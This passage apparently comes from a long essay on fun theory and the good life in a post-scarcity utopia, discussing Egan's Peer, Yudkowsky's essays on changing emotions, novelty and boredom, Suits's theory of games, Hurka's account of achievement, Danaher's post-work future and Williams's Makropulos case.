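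But Kate's boredom is less arbitrary than Peer's joy, because it would lift if she found something better to do, whereas Peer would be equally delighted with whatever the exoself had picked. Pearce's gradients are meant to keep moods responsive in this way. With them, Peer could be very happy at the lathe and slightly happier writing an opera, and in time the difference would probably draw him away from the lathe. His story is therefore a strong objection to pleasure that doesn't depend on what a person is doing, but a weak one to people being much happier than they are now.

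### Disgust and unfamiliarity

Several readers of *Complex Novelty* defended Peer. One pointed out that nobody makes him carve table legs, and another that people can enjoy making things without learning anything from it. A third found proving useless theorems for eternity more horrifying. Yudkowsky took the table legs as a sign that Peer had run out of better things to do, while one commenter thought that the exoself had happened to pick them next. The novel gives both readings some support. The choice is random, but Peer also tells Kate that if he narrowed the range of options, he would soon be repeating himself.

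Yudkowsky's own example of Benjamin Franklin helps Peer's defenders. If a better future would disgust a visitor at first, then disgust at Peer doesn't prove that his life is bad. Bostrom jokingly makes the same reply in a remark Alexander quotes, saying that the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier. That is one more than Peer's total of table legs. It comes to about two cups a day, which hardly anyone would find horrifying.

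Comparing Peer with a more familiar person helps show how much of the disgust comes from unfamiliarity. A human woodturner might love his trade from his apprenticeship on and make six table legs a day for forty years. Most people would respect him, so repetition alone can't be what is wrong with Peer's life. But if the woodturner's table legs all went into a warehouse and never became tables, and he hadn't seen the woman he loves for almost ten years because he was too busy making them, his life would be sad even though nothing about it is futuristic. Unfamiliarity may explain the shock at the number of legs and at Peer being software, but it can't explain the objection to the waste or the neglect. It is harder to say whether it also matters that a program chose Peer's passion for him, since nobody chooses their first passions either.

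### Environments before minds

In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky advises designers to ask what they can do by changing the environment before they think about changing minds, and then to prefer small changes to minds over big ones. He gives his reasons in *Changing Emotions* (2009).

Yudkowsky's main example is a man who wrote on a mailing list about making a female but "otherwise identical" copy of himself. Yudkowsky replies that this is far easier to say than to do. The brain areas that sense and move the body would need new maps. A judo expert would have to relearn judo, or have an AI adjust his skills. The man would also need new mental habits, since he has only learned to operate his own kind of brain. Even his memories would be a problem, because they are patterns in circuits that would no longer exist in their old form.

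Engineers could rewrite the memories as well, but Yudkowsky thinks this would kill the man and replace him with someone else. To keep him the same person, the engineers would have to build a brain that could run both the old circuits and the new ones. Evolution has never tested such a brain, and it would have to work at every stage of the conversion.

A commenter who had transitioned from male to female objected that Yudkowsky assumed gendered behaviour is hard-wired. In her experience, gender identity worked like any other social identity. This is a good objection to the example, and people who transition today need nothing like the surgery he describes. His engineering problem would still arise for any change that required rewriting the brain on that scale.

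Emotions are especially dangerous to alter because, in Yudkowsky's words, "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." Someone who ruins her kitchen can still see the damage, but deleting her boredom removes a feeling that might have helped her notice that something was wrong. Egan describes how this could feel. As Peer's passion for carpentry starts to end, he looks round at his tools and varnish, and losing his love of them seems to him like the definition of extinction. A moment later, the change has removed that feeling too.

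Deciding beforehand that you will change back doesn't help much. Yudkowsky asks why your past self's wish should bind your present self. An automatic reset would solve the technical problem, but it would overrule someone who now wants to stay as they are.

### Whether the rule is more than caution

Suppose that a superintelligence could edit minds without mistakes. Most of the reasons for caution in *Changing Emotions* would then disappear, because nobody would end up with a broken or half-finished brain. Yudkowsky would also welcome new emotions, and he doesn't treat the present ones as sacred. He doubts that anyone will still want chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun grows cold. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he even accepts changing people so that they don't mind being unnecessary, as one solution to the problem of overpowering machines.

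Even with perfect tools, a large enough change might end the person it was meant to benefit. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, reads Peer as a series of people joined only by a thin thread of memory. By the end of the novel, Peer no longer believes that one real person lasts through all the changes, and Farnell thinks he has crossed the line between transforming himself and dying. A commenter on *Changing Emotions* argued instead that there is no objective fact about whether you survive such a change, so you can simply decide that it is still you.

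It is easier to believe that a person survives being changed if the changes are small. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is written in the voice of one of the reader's possible future selves, who calls himself a later phase of the reader, "like the flower that follows the seed". Children turn into adults with very different desires, and few adults regret it. But small changes also add up. Bostrom compares improving the world to plastic surgery, where removing a wart makes a face look better but one supposed improvement after another eventually makes it look worse. The same could happen to a mind. Changing slowly gives a person many chances to stop, but they only help if the changes haven't damaged her ability to notice that she should.

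The other difficulty is who gets to judge. You can compare new surroundings with old ones and say which you prefer, but if a designer changes what you care about, your approval afterwards may show only that the procedure worked. Yudkowsky's *Changing Emotions* ends by asking what separates good emotional changes from bad ones, but doesn't offer an answer. Fun theory's usual test is whether you would want something on reflection, and it can help here only if you reflect before you are changed.

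The rule is mostly a precaution, but it also assumes that people's existing concerns should count in deciding which new concerns replace them. Peer need not accept this, since he is content to let chance decide. A designer also cannot fully obey the rule, because surroundings change minds too. A child who grew up without hunger, danger or chores would want different things than her great-grandparents did, without having agreed to the change.

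### A century as Napoleon

Alexander suggests a way to combine a hard life with an easy one. You enter a simulation with at most a vague memory of your past and live as Napoleon, starting in Corsica in 1769. After a century, you return to utopia. The designer makes your surroundings difficult and alters your mind just enough for you to take them seriously. On the retreat from Moscow, you don't know that you'll return to warmth and safety, so the struggle feels real. Alexander adds that the simulation could leave out the dull stretches of history or, if you hate the cold, have you invade Cancun instead of Russia.

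Consent is a problem because the person freezing outside Moscow as Napoleon has no memory of the utopia in which it was given. He can't ask to stop, because he doesn't know there is anything to stop. A patient under general anaesthetic can't withdraw consent either, but unlike Napoleon, she feels nothing. If memory is a large part of what makes someone the same person, then signing up for this is uncomfortably close to volunteering somebody else.

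Peer tries something similar. When his passion for table legs gives way to one for beetles, he invents a false past as a Victorian naturalist so that he can forget he was ever Peer. Kate loses track of him for twenty-nine days. When she reaches him, they find about a hundred pages of notes and drawings signed by a Sir William Baxter. Peer doesn't recognize the name and has no interest in sketching beetles, and he gets no benefit from whatever Baxter gained in those days.

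A designer could reduce this risk by starting with a week instead of a century and restoring the player's memories of both lives at the end. The player could then decide whether the week had been worth it before agreeing to a year. Her consent would be much better informed, though Napoleon would still have no way to stop.

The simulation could also harm the other people in it. Alexander notes that eighteenth-century France was full of starving peasants, prisoners and smallpox victims, and that even people who escaped these hardships didn't get to be Napoleon. If the designer creates conscious people to fill these roles, they will suffer without their consent to make someone else's life more interesting, which would be far worse than the boredom the simulation was meant to cure.

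The peasants could instead be puppets with no inner life, like the crowds in the streets of Egan's city. Then only Napoleon would suffer. But his friends and lovers would have no inner life either, like Yudkowsky's catgirls, and he would have spent a hundred years alone without knowing it.

Volunteers who had also suppressed their memories would be real companions, and they would have consented as much as the emperor had. But a realistic France needs millions of peasants for each Napoleon, and few people would volunteer for a life that included smallpox. The volunteers would also remember the emperor afterwards. Alexander imagines the embarrassment of waking up in heaven and learning that you had owned slaves and never questioned it. A player who restored slavery, as the real Napoleon did in French colonies in 1802, would wake up among the people he had enslaved.

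These problems are much smaller if the player keeps her memory. She can leave whenever she likes, and puppets no longer deceive her, because she knows what they are. But she also knows that no real army is freezing outside Moscow, so she needs some other reason to care how the campaign ends.

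## Games and chosen obstacles as the source of difficulty

A player who fights Napoleon's campaigns with her memory intact is in much the same position as a chess player. People lose sleep over how to trap a wooden king, though nobody believes the king matters. Games are therefore an obvious place to look for difficulty once it no longer arises naturally. Suits, whose *Grasshopper* made games central to utopia, began by asking what a game is.

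### What makes an activity a game

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used games as his chief example of things that share no defining feature, only loose family resemblances. Bernard Suits thought games could be defined. His phrase about voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles is the short form of his definition. The full version has four parts, all present in a 200-metre sprint. *Bernard Suits on Capacities* (Yorke, 2018) labels the parts with Suits's own terms, including "lusory", from the Latin word for play.

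- The prelusory goal is the result that the players aim at, described without mentioning the game. For a sprinter, it is to cross a line on the track before anyone else does.
- The lusory means are the methods that the rules allow, in this case running round the bend on your own legs.
- The constitutive rules forbid more efficient methods, such as cutting across the infield or riding a motorbike.
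- The lusory attitude is the players' willingness to accept those rules because the race couldn't happen without them.

In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka explains why games require the lusory attitude, using the example of a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer isn't playing, because he uses an inefficient method only out of necessity. In a solved world he could have the machine for free. If he still used a scythe because he enjoyed the challenge, he would be playing a game, even though his movements would be the same.

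An obstacle looks absurd to anyone who hasn't accepted it. In an extract from *The Grasshopper* in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games*, a man on his way to a concert at C is annoyed to hear that he can't go through B. Another man explains that he likes racing a rival from A to C without going through B. The organisers must have thought the concertgoer was in the race. A designer can't give people a game just by putting an obstacle in their way, because they also have to agree to play.

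Suits also described people who join a game without the right attitude. Triflers follow the rules but ignore the goal, cheats want the goal but ignore the rules, and spoilsports care about neither (The Marginalian, 2026). In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell retells Suits's story of two cheats, the bored retired generals Ivan and Abdul. During a chess match, they resort to quick-drying glue and then brawl. They decide that the only contest without artificial rules is a fight to the death and agree to start the next morning, but the agreed starting time is also an artificial rule.

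### Striver, Seeker and the last thing left to do

In Suits's utopia, machines grant every material wish, psychological treatment has ended people's conflicts with one another, and everything that anyone could know is already known. He argued that the activities that fill a life now would then disappear. Work would end because its purpose is to free people from having to work. There would be no wrongs to right. Art would lose its subject matter because hope, fear and tragedy would be gone. Suits thought that even love and friendship would fade when people had nothing to share or admire.

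Two of Suits's characters, Striver and Seeker, find something to do anyway. Striver wants to build houses. He could get them by wishing, but he chooses carpentry because it takes more skill. Seeker wants to discover scientific truths. The computers already hold them, so he has to avoid looking them up, as someone doing a crossword avoids the answers at the back. Both men give up an efficient method for the sake of the activity, which makes them game players by Suits's definition. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, calls such pursuits games by default, because nobody invented them as games.

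Games restore much of what Suits had eliminated from his utopia. Players can admire one another's skill and share victories, so friendship is possible again, and artists have triumphs and defeats to portray. Suits concluded that a life of games was the ideal of existence, though he ended up doubting that his utopians could bear to think of their lives as merely games.

Suits concludes too quickly that playing games is the supreme good. Friends admire kindness and wit as well as success, and people who have everything they need could still enjoy each other's company, a good book or Bostrom's cup of tea. Hurka doesn't accept Suits's conclusion either, and the philosopher J. S. Russell argued in 2022 that idleness would be a more attractive ideal than games in Suits's utopia. Suits made a better case for the narrower claim that anyone there who still wants to strive for something will have to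 do it more or less as a game.

Some people love their work for its own sake and might continue it in utopia without thinking of it as a game. Suits dealt with them in a sequel, *Return of the Grasshopper*, which was published in full in 2023, sixteen years after his death. According to Sailors (2023) in *Grasshoppers in the House*, he replied that they would be playing without knowing it. He listed six ways this can happen, such as not realising that you have ruled out an easier method. Such games would be "occupational methadone", weaning people off a life centred on work. At the end of the sequel, work-loving Ants beg the Grasshoppers for something to do. The Grasshoppers invite them in to play, and the Ants who can't adapt stay outside and die.

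This reply relies on a very broad idea of a game. A mother who turns down a robot nanny also rejects a more efficient method, but she does so because she wants to be a mother to her child, and it would be odd to call raising her child a game. If everything people still do in utopia counts as a game, a designer learns very little from the claim that they would play games.

### Why difficulty might be worth having

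Striver's house is no better than one from the machine, so it isn't obvious what he gained by building it himself. Hurka thinks the gain lies in the difficulty. Tying your shoelaces isn't an achievement unless a disability makes it hard, and building up a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale, mostly because it is harder.

Hurka finds further support in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like. Someone in it may feel that she is climbing Everest, but she isn't climbing anything. Hurka thinks she lacks a real connection between her mind and the world. Knowledge is one such connection, because a person who has it holds beliefs that fit the world. Achievement is another, because a person who achieves something makes the world fit her aims and doesn't do it by luck.

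Hurka offers a deliberately artificial way to measure this. Each goal you achieve is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal you achieved as a means to it. Suppose a main goal depends on two smaller ones, and each of those depends on two smaller still. The four at the bottom are worth 1 each, the two in the middle 3 each and the main goal 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected achievements would be worth only 7. Someone who completes every step but fails at the main goal scores 10, and someone who reaches it by pushing a button scores 1.

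By this measure, a trivial goal can still be worth pursuing the hard way. The measure also partly explains what is wrong with Peer's table legs, since Hurka suggests giving little value to steps that merely repeat one another. But a complicated tax return would also score very well, because it has a hierarchy of smaller tasks, needs several skills and rewards precision.

Hurka also argues that if difficulty is good, loving it for its own sake is a further good. Very few people feel this love for difficult chores such as tax returns. Someone who plays golf at least partly for love of its difficulty has both goods, while a professional who cares only about the money has just the first.

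Games are still less valuable than equally hard work that does some good. Hurka compares winning a high-level chess tournament with freeing a nation from oppression, and thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. In Suits's utopia, people could play at farming or medicine and follow every step that farmers and doctors follow now, but nobody would need the food or the treatment. Hurka concludes that utopia would lack an important good because it is perfect. He adds that it could still be better overall than any world where people's efforts were useful. That seems right, since people who are sick or hungry would presumably prefer a world without illness or hunger.

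In his exchange with Hurka, Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* objects to both accounts and offers a third. The disagreement affects what a designer should build. Hurka sees little value in rock, paper, scissors because it isn't challenging, but if play is what counts, a silly party game can be as worthwhile as chess. A designer can supply both kinds of game without settling the question, but should be wary of assuming that a harder world is always better.

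### Danaher's life of games

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) applies Suits's ideas about a distant utopia to a world in which machines have taken most jobs. Danaher recommends leaving science, production and the relief of suffering largely to the machines. People would spend their time on family, friends and games.

He adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose and the players know this. Winning doesn't cure anyone or add to human knowledge, except by accident. The condition excludes parenthood, and also religion, since believers don't regard salvation as trivial. What happens inside a game is still real, and players can acquire skills, make friends and suffer disappointment.

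Danaher's main argument concerns craft. People often think master cabinetmakers and chess players live well because they devote themselves to doing something extremely well. Having to make a living from a craft tends to spoil it, for example by pushing a cabinetmaker towards cheap mass production. In a world of games, she could take as long as she needed to make a drawer well. This is appealing, but most cabinetmakers also want somebody to use the drawer. She would need friends who preferred her drawers to machine-made ones, so Danaher's argument also depends on the social ties that Bostrom relies on.

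Another argument draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's ranking of human activities. She put labour, which keeps the body alive, at the bottom, and work, which makes lasting things, above it. At the top she put action, which means doing something new among other people. Danaher thinks games leave room for action, because players invent new moves and new games in front of their peers. He doesn't rely much on this argument, since it will persuade only those who accept Arendt's ranking.

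Danaher also considers the fear that people without jobs would sink into idleness. He replies that trials of basic income, a regular payment with no conditions attached, suggest that recipients don't stop making an effort. However, effort was still rewarded during those trials, so they can't show what people would do if it never were. His other reply, which he takes from the philosopher Brian O'Connor, is that idleness may not be a vice, because an idle person is free from other people's demands and can live as she chooses. If that's true, a designer should make games available without worrying about how many people play them.

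Danaher answers the complaint that such a life would be impoverished partly with the example of driverless cars. If they were much safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving yourself and put others at risk. The same could be true of surgery or research once machines did them better. This is a better reason for choosing trivial goals than the argument from craft. A solved world would be full of enthusiastic amateurs, and games would let them make mistakes without endangering anyone.

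### Better work instead of no work

Yudkowsky was less willing to give up on work. In his 2008 essay *High Challenge*, he imagines a future in which machines do everything and people play computer games to avoid boredom. But the games take effort, so somebody writes a program to play the hard parts. Making the games easier would be simpler, and the process ends with people staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN". He considers computer games only synthetic work, and suggests "removing low-quality work to make way for high-quality work" rather than getting rid of work.

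The screen is absurd because winning is not the only thing that matters in a game. Yudkowsky distinguishes goals about a state of the world, which he calls 3D, from goals about how things go over time, which he calls 4D. If you care only about the final state, the routes to it differ only in the time and effort they take, so pressing a button is best. But if you care about the whole course of events, pressing the button may destroy what you wanted.

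Some goals are about the final state. If you had worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years and an alien superintelligence offered you one for thirty dollars, Yudkowsky says you should take it, because even one patient's suffering outweighs the fun you might have had. But a civilisation can't rely on such goals indefinitely, because they are finished once achieved. In the long run, it needs goals that are good to pursue as well as good to achieve.

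He doesn't think the journey is all that matters, though. In a race, he wants the other runners to be real and the result to depend on your skill and willpower. A conscious being also has to experience the race, so a mindless simulation of a trillion races would be worth nothing.

It is harder to say what high-quality work would be once machines could do all of it better. If nobody needs the result, a fascinating engineering project looks a lot like Striver's carpentry. But a reader pointed out in the comments on the essay that an extraordinarily efficient way of doing something is an invention in real life, whereas in a game it usually counts as cheating and the developers remove it. Removing such methods would be a serious loss for people who enjoy finding clever ways round a problem. Yudkowsky's example of a race between robot cars suggests a remedy, since a clever new engine is a legitimate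 way to win a contest to build the fastest car.

### Whether games could fill an endless summer

Suits feared that Striver's carpentry and today's pastimes would not be enough. He urged people to design better games now and store them up like food for the winter, in case utopia turned out to be an "endless and endlessly boring summer". He said these games would be magnificent but said almost nothing else about what they would be like.

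Yorke argues that this silence creates a dilemma. If utopian games are much like ours, they won't keep people interested for an endless life. If they are very different, people today can't know what they are like, and so have no good reason to accept that a life spent playing them is ideal.

Yorke supports the first half by ruling out familiar games one by one. Noughts and crosses is dull once you know the strategy, and Snakes and Ladders gives you no decisions to make. Chess might also become dull for people with endless time and complete knowledge. Poker needs stakes, which mean nothing when everybody can have anything, although Suits thought bridge would survive. Yorke also excludes boxing, because it injures people, and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, because players have to lie.

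Some of these exclusions are too strict. Yorke allows feints in football, and lying in Diplomacy is much the same because all the players have agreed to it. Chess would lose its mystery only if the players could memorize perfect play. A perfect strategy on a computer need not spoil the game for two people with ordinary memories, and people still play chess and Go even though they cannot beat the best machines.

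To illustrate the other half of the dilemma, Yorke imagines a Neanderthal trying to design a game for us. The Neanderthal would probably come up with Throw-a-Rock, and our best games, such as Tetris, might seem just as crude to people who had never known scarcity. We can't know whether they would find competition vulgar.

On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher says that Yorke's argument needs the premise that Suits's utopia makes sense only if we have a clear idea of what its games will involve. This premise is too strong. Parents can reasonably hope that their baby will have good friends without any idea who those friends will be. A Neanderthal couldn't have foreseen Tetris, but he could have hoped that his descendants would enjoy their games, and he would have been right. Yorke does show that we can't design the games in advance, so Suits was wrong to think we have a duty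 to.

Deborah Vossen's *Utopia is Intelligible and Game-Playing is What Makes Utopia Intelligible* (2016) defended Suits before Yorke published his challenge. The claim in her title has some merit. It is hard to imagine being a person with no needs, but anyone who has tried to beat a friend at tennis understands why such a person might spend the afternoon trying to win.

This defence works only if games are possible in utopia. *Are there really games in Utopia?* (Erspamer and Ridge, 2021) argues that Suits's own definitions make them impossible there. Suits said that the rules of a game impose inefficiency, and he defined efficiency as using as little as possible of some limited resource. But nothing in his utopia is limited, so no rules there can impose inefficiency.

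Suits seems to have an answer in *Return of the Grasshopper*, where he calls games "scarcity generators". Playing cards are plentiful, but a card game limits the supply to fifty-two. Erspamer and Ridge reply that this isn't enough. If the goal is simply to get a ball into a hole, a machine can do it instantly and for free, so the resources are still unlimited. If the goal is to win at golf, the rules haven't excluded a quicker way, because the only way to win at golf is to play it.

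They favour a repair that Hurka proposed in 2019, which replaces inefficiency with difficulty. A hole-in-one from a long way off is hard even when balls and clubs are free. The contradiction is therefore a fault in Suits's wording more than in his utopia. The repair is also more useful to a designer, because people in an effortless world miss difficulty rather than scarcity.

Yorke later offered a more hopeful reading. In *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, he suggests that good games draw out abilities that daily life leaves unused. For example, people had little use for the ability to pedal before someone invented the pedal. He also imagines a sport in which players control their moves electronically by flexing their back muscles. If he is right, future games are partly knowable, because they would use abilities that people already have. They would be harder to know if utopians redesigned their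 bodies and gained new abilities.

In a 2024 reply, the philosopher Rust argues that utopian games are intelligible because we already play some of them. He means what Suits called open games, which have no built-in end. In a friendly ping-pong rally, for example, the aim is to keep the ball in play. The philosopher Steffen Borge accepts that we can understand such games but doubts that they would grip anyone's imagination.

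Borge is surely right about ping-pong. Rust's better example is the open game of inventing games for others, as in the television comedy *The Good Place*, where a character who has spent thousands of years on games with fixed endings becomes a designer herself. Designing games changes as the players change, so it should last much longer than any one game, though it depends on other people still wanting to play. Rust notes that "endless summer" is the only sign in the text that Suits had immortality in mind. If people eventually chose to die, games would only have to last until then, and Yorke's objection to familiar games would be much weaker.

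### Sport without surprises

Even a game that never ran out might lose its excitement if people understood it too well. Alexander's *Book Review* gives the example of weightlifting, which is exciting partly because nobody fully understands the biology or the training that determines how much a person can lift. An unknown lifter could always turn out to have a hidden gift, or someone could discover a better way to train.

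Now suppose that a genetic test reveals your exact potential and that scientists have found the perfect training programme for you. A computer that is never wrong tells you what you will be able to lift in one year and in two. Only a few people with the best genes would bother to compete, and whoever followed the programme most exactly would win. Alexander imagines one of them losing his chance of gold because he missed a session for his mother's funeral.

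Alexander grants that team sports would be harder to predict. A computer might give the Red Sox a 78.6% chance of winning because it couldn't foresee a gust of wind. But if people lived in robot bodies, the richest player could buy the best body. Sport would need strict rules about unfair advantages, and he expects most sporting "talent" would consist of arguing over what counted as unfair.

Perfect prediction would remove the suspense from sport but leave the athlete's achievement intact. If a computer forecasts that you will lift 140 kilograms after two years of training, you still have to do the training. Hurka's account of achievement requires that you succeed by more than luck, so a reliable forecast doesn't diminish it. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky says that you can have a real chance of losing even if physics determines the result, as long as no outside intelligence has chosen you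 to win. The loss of suspense would still matter, because many spectators watch mainly for it.

Weightlifting is also unusually easy to predict, since two lifters hardly affect each other's performance. In a penalty shoot-out, the goalkeeper tries to guess where the striker will aim, and the striker tries to aim somewhere else. If a computer announced that the striker would shoot left, the goalkeeper would dive left and the striker would shoot right, making the prediction wrong. Players in such games do best by being unpredictable. Someone who picks rock, paper and scissors at random, each a third of the time, will on average win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw the rest, however well her opponent understands the game. A machine that secretly read the players' minds might still predict the result, but it wouldn't spoil the match if it didn't reveal the prediction.

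Players could also agree to know less or to be less able. Yorke suggests that they might ask their machines to give them a limp to make football more interesting, or to delete everything they had learned from chess manuals. He worries that this amounts to self-harm, which Suits's utopia excludes. Most people would only need to skip the genetic test, just as readers of detective novels don't read the last page first. Serious competitors would need a rule against taking the test, because anyone who secretly took it could train better than the rest.

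Games played in robot bodies would need a different kind of rule. A basketball hoop is at a sensible height only because human bodies vary within fairly narrow limits, so Yorke concludes that people who could change shape at will would have to agree on restrictions before they could play. Some sports already have similar restrictions, such as weight classes in boxing and sailing races in which everyone must use the same kind of boat.

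But such rules can't remove every difference between the players. In an appendix to *Return of the Grasshopper*, Suits argues that everybody wins in a perfectly fair competitive game, so there is no competition. Somebody has to decide which advantages count as skill and which count as cheating, and Alexander is probably right that people would argue about it endlessly.

Arguments over rules about competitors' bodies would matter most in elite sport, where tiny advantages decide who wins. Someone trying to beat her own best time doesn't need a rule about anyone else's body. Most people who play five-a-side football know they will never play in a World Cup, but they still play regularly.

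## Keeping a supply of new things to learn and discover

Someone can keep learning from a weekly game of five-a-side for decades, but probably not for ten thousand years. Yorke's dilemma about games applies to other pastimes too, since anyone who lives long enough might learn everything there is to learn from them. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky asks how much there is to learn and whether a mind could ever learn all of it.

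### How learning uses up fun

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Suppose an intelligent adult who has never seen anything like one picks up a scrambled cube and struggles with it. She finds sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave the rest where they were. She can then use each sequence as a single tool, which he calls an operator. She also discovers parity, a hidden rule that makes some arrangements impossible, such as a cube with just two pieces swapped. As a child, Yudkowsky worked on a cube on and off for months before a library book helped him discover that it was unsolvable, because someone had taken it apart and put it back together incorrectly.

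Her second cube may still be hard enough to enjoy, but it won't surprise her as the first one did. A larger cube, or even a four-dimensional one, probably won't teach her anything as basic as parity. "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun," Yudkowsky writes. His reason is that an insight makes later problems easier.

Quick learners therefore get through a given set of puzzles sooner, and chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human. But a larger mind can also learn from problems that a smaller one couldn't solve at all. A chimpanzee, for example, almost certainly can't learn about parity from a Rubik's Cube. Becoming stupid enough to find making table legs difficult again would relieve boredom with easy tasks, but it would also put harder problems out of reach.

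Fun space, the range of problems that suit a given mind, shifts as a person learns. Solving a Rubik's Cube, for example, makes it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes such rearrangements. A long life gets duller if old problems become too easy faster than new ones come within reach.

### How large fun space might be

A mind that can hold *N* bits of information can represent 2^*N* different problems, but most are trivial, hopeless or too similar to one another to be fun. Yudkowsky supposes that the number of fun problems grows only as *N*². For *N* = 20, that gives 400 fun problems out of about a million, and for *N* = 100, it gives 10,000 out of about 10^30. He thinks that even at this much slower rate, a mind of any realistic size would have more fun available than it could handle.

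*N*² is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate. The number of fun problems is finite for any fixed *N*, so a person whose mind never grew would eventually run out of them. Yudkowsky expects people to become more intelligent long before then. He thinks it would be sad to leave each level of intelligence having explored almost none of it, and that a better world needs no more tragedy than this.

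The number of problems also doesn't measure how good they are. People might collect all the insights as deep as parity, then the shallower ones, until the only things left to learn were facts such as 845 × 109 = 92,105, which is new to nearly everyone but isn't fun.

Yudkowsky argues against this possibility using the busy beaver problem. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. Its number of states measures the table's size. Some of these machines eventually stop and others run forever. The busy beaver number BB(*N*) is the largest number of steps that any machine with *N* states can take before stopping, if it starts with a blank tape. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth was believed to be 47,176,870 when Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024.

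Anyone who knew BB(*N*) could tell whether an *N*-state machine would ever stop by running it for that many steps. If it was still going after that, it would go on forever. But Alan Turing proved that no single program can settle this question for every machine, so no single program can produce all the busy beaver numbers. If a finite set of insights were enough to find them all, someone could turn it into such a program. The search must therefore keep requiring ideas that don't follow from the earlier ones.

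Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive. It gives good reason to think that mathematics will never run out of facts beyond the reach of existing methods, but those facts may not be deep or enjoyable. General methods handled all but thirteen of the roughly 181 million machines covered by the 2024 proof, so even a new busy beaver number can involve a great deal of routine work for each new idea. Finding later busy beaver numbers would also take vastly longer than any universe like ours is likely to allow. A commenter asked what use BB(254) would be to anyone, and Yudkowsky admits that most people wouldn't want to spend eternity on slightly larger Turing machines.

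### Which kinds of repetition are boring

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) suggests that people need novelty mainly at the middle levels of life. Processes at the bottom, such as breathing and cell division, have to repeat so that anything else can happen. Very general activities and values at the top, such as thinking and caring about other people, can stay the same forever because they leave room for an immense variety of lives. People do get tired of the particular games, books and projects in between, and trivial changes, such as recolouring a few pixels in a Super Mario level, don't make these new.

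Yudkowsky illustrates the top level with a conscious chess computer. Each game seems different to it until it gains access to its own program and watches the same code evaluate every position. It might then find every game equally dull. He has a small fear, which he calls unreasonable, that fully understanding intelligence would bore him in the same way. He suggests that people who could edit their minds might exempt these top-level processes from boredom, or stop noticing them.

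A commenter proposed a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with something they do only as a means to something else. Driving is complicated and repetitive, but few drivers mind if they want to get where they are going. If this is right, a solved world has a problem that Yudkowsky's rule doesn't cover, because fewer activities there would be a means to anything. Games would help, since a player who wants to finish a level doesn't get bored with jumping.

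Yudkowsky doesn't think every intelligent being would want novelty. A machine that only wanted paperclips would look for better ways to make them at first, but would search less and less as the improvements got smaller. It would then use the best method it had found forever. Aliens without human boredom might likewise spend all their time on the most exciting level of the best video game they had ever found. People evolved boredom because exploring was useful, but now they value novelty for its own sake.

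If so, the case for novelty depends on what people like, and the economist Robin Hanson doubted that Yudkowsky had described this correctly. He replied that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. In his view, they may want a new car every year, but for status rather than to learn anything from it. Another commenter answered that such lives vary more than they appear to from a distance, and that these people would find a truly static world unbearable.

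Both could be right. Someone may need a change of scene, food and company without needing to learn anything from it. Yudkowsky's definition of novelty requires a learnable element, which fits a mathematician better than a man who has gone bowling every Thursday for thirty years. A designer should let him keep bowling. Another reader pointed out that people who want ever more complex fun will use far more energy than people who are content with Mario Kart. If everyone gets an equal share of energy, the Mario Kart players can make theirs last much longer.

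### How fast a life would have to improve

People also get used to good things. In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), Yudkowsky cites studies in which lottery winners were not significantly happier than average after a few years or even months. He asks whether people could avoid this by improving their lives so quickly that each improvement arrived before the pleasure of the last one had worn off.

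Suppose the value of a life grows with the cube of brain size and someone demands 2% more value every year. Her life must then become a thousand times as valuable about every 350 years, which requires a brain ten times as large. After 28,000 years, she would need eighty of these tenfold increases, for a brain 10^80 times its original size. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so she would run out of material by then.

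This estimate is too generous because it starts from a brain made of one atom. A human brain already has about 10^26 atoms, which leaves room for 54 tenfold increases, or roughly 19,000 years. Even then, she would have to collect material from galaxies billions of light years away and share it with nobody. Reducing the population to a tenth would give each person only another 350 years.

She could last far longer if she were satisfied with a fixed addition each year. If her brain grew each year by 2% of its original size, it would be only 561 times as large after 28,000 years. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of growth could continue until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology.

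A great deal depends on whether people need percentage growth. Yudkowsky gives two reasons why they might. One is Weber's law, which says that people notice a change in proportion to what they already have, so an extra candle is obvious in a dark room but goes unnoticed in a bright one. The other is that a larger mind forms larger memories and needs more space for them. Neither reason is conclusive, because it is far from clear that a good life has to get noticeably better every year. One commenter thought he could be happy if his fortunes just rose and fell enough, because his memory was too poor for him to need more.

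Yudkowsky also considers that a person's surroundings may have little lasting effect on their happiness. Some twin studies suggest that up to 80% of the variation in happiness comes from genes or something else that twins share. If people always drift back to an inherited level of happiness, he would delete that tendency "without a qualm", despite his usual rule of changing environments before minds. A reader objected that a low natural level of happiness drove them to create things.

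### Tedium, tea and surprise

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would become intolerable however much it contained. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent, and she eventually refuses to take more of it and dies.

Williams thought her problem came from more than bad luck or a lack of imagination. He argued that if her character stays the same, everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of that character has already happened to her. If her character changes enough to make life feel new again, it isn't clear why she should look forward to a life whose aims she doesn't share.

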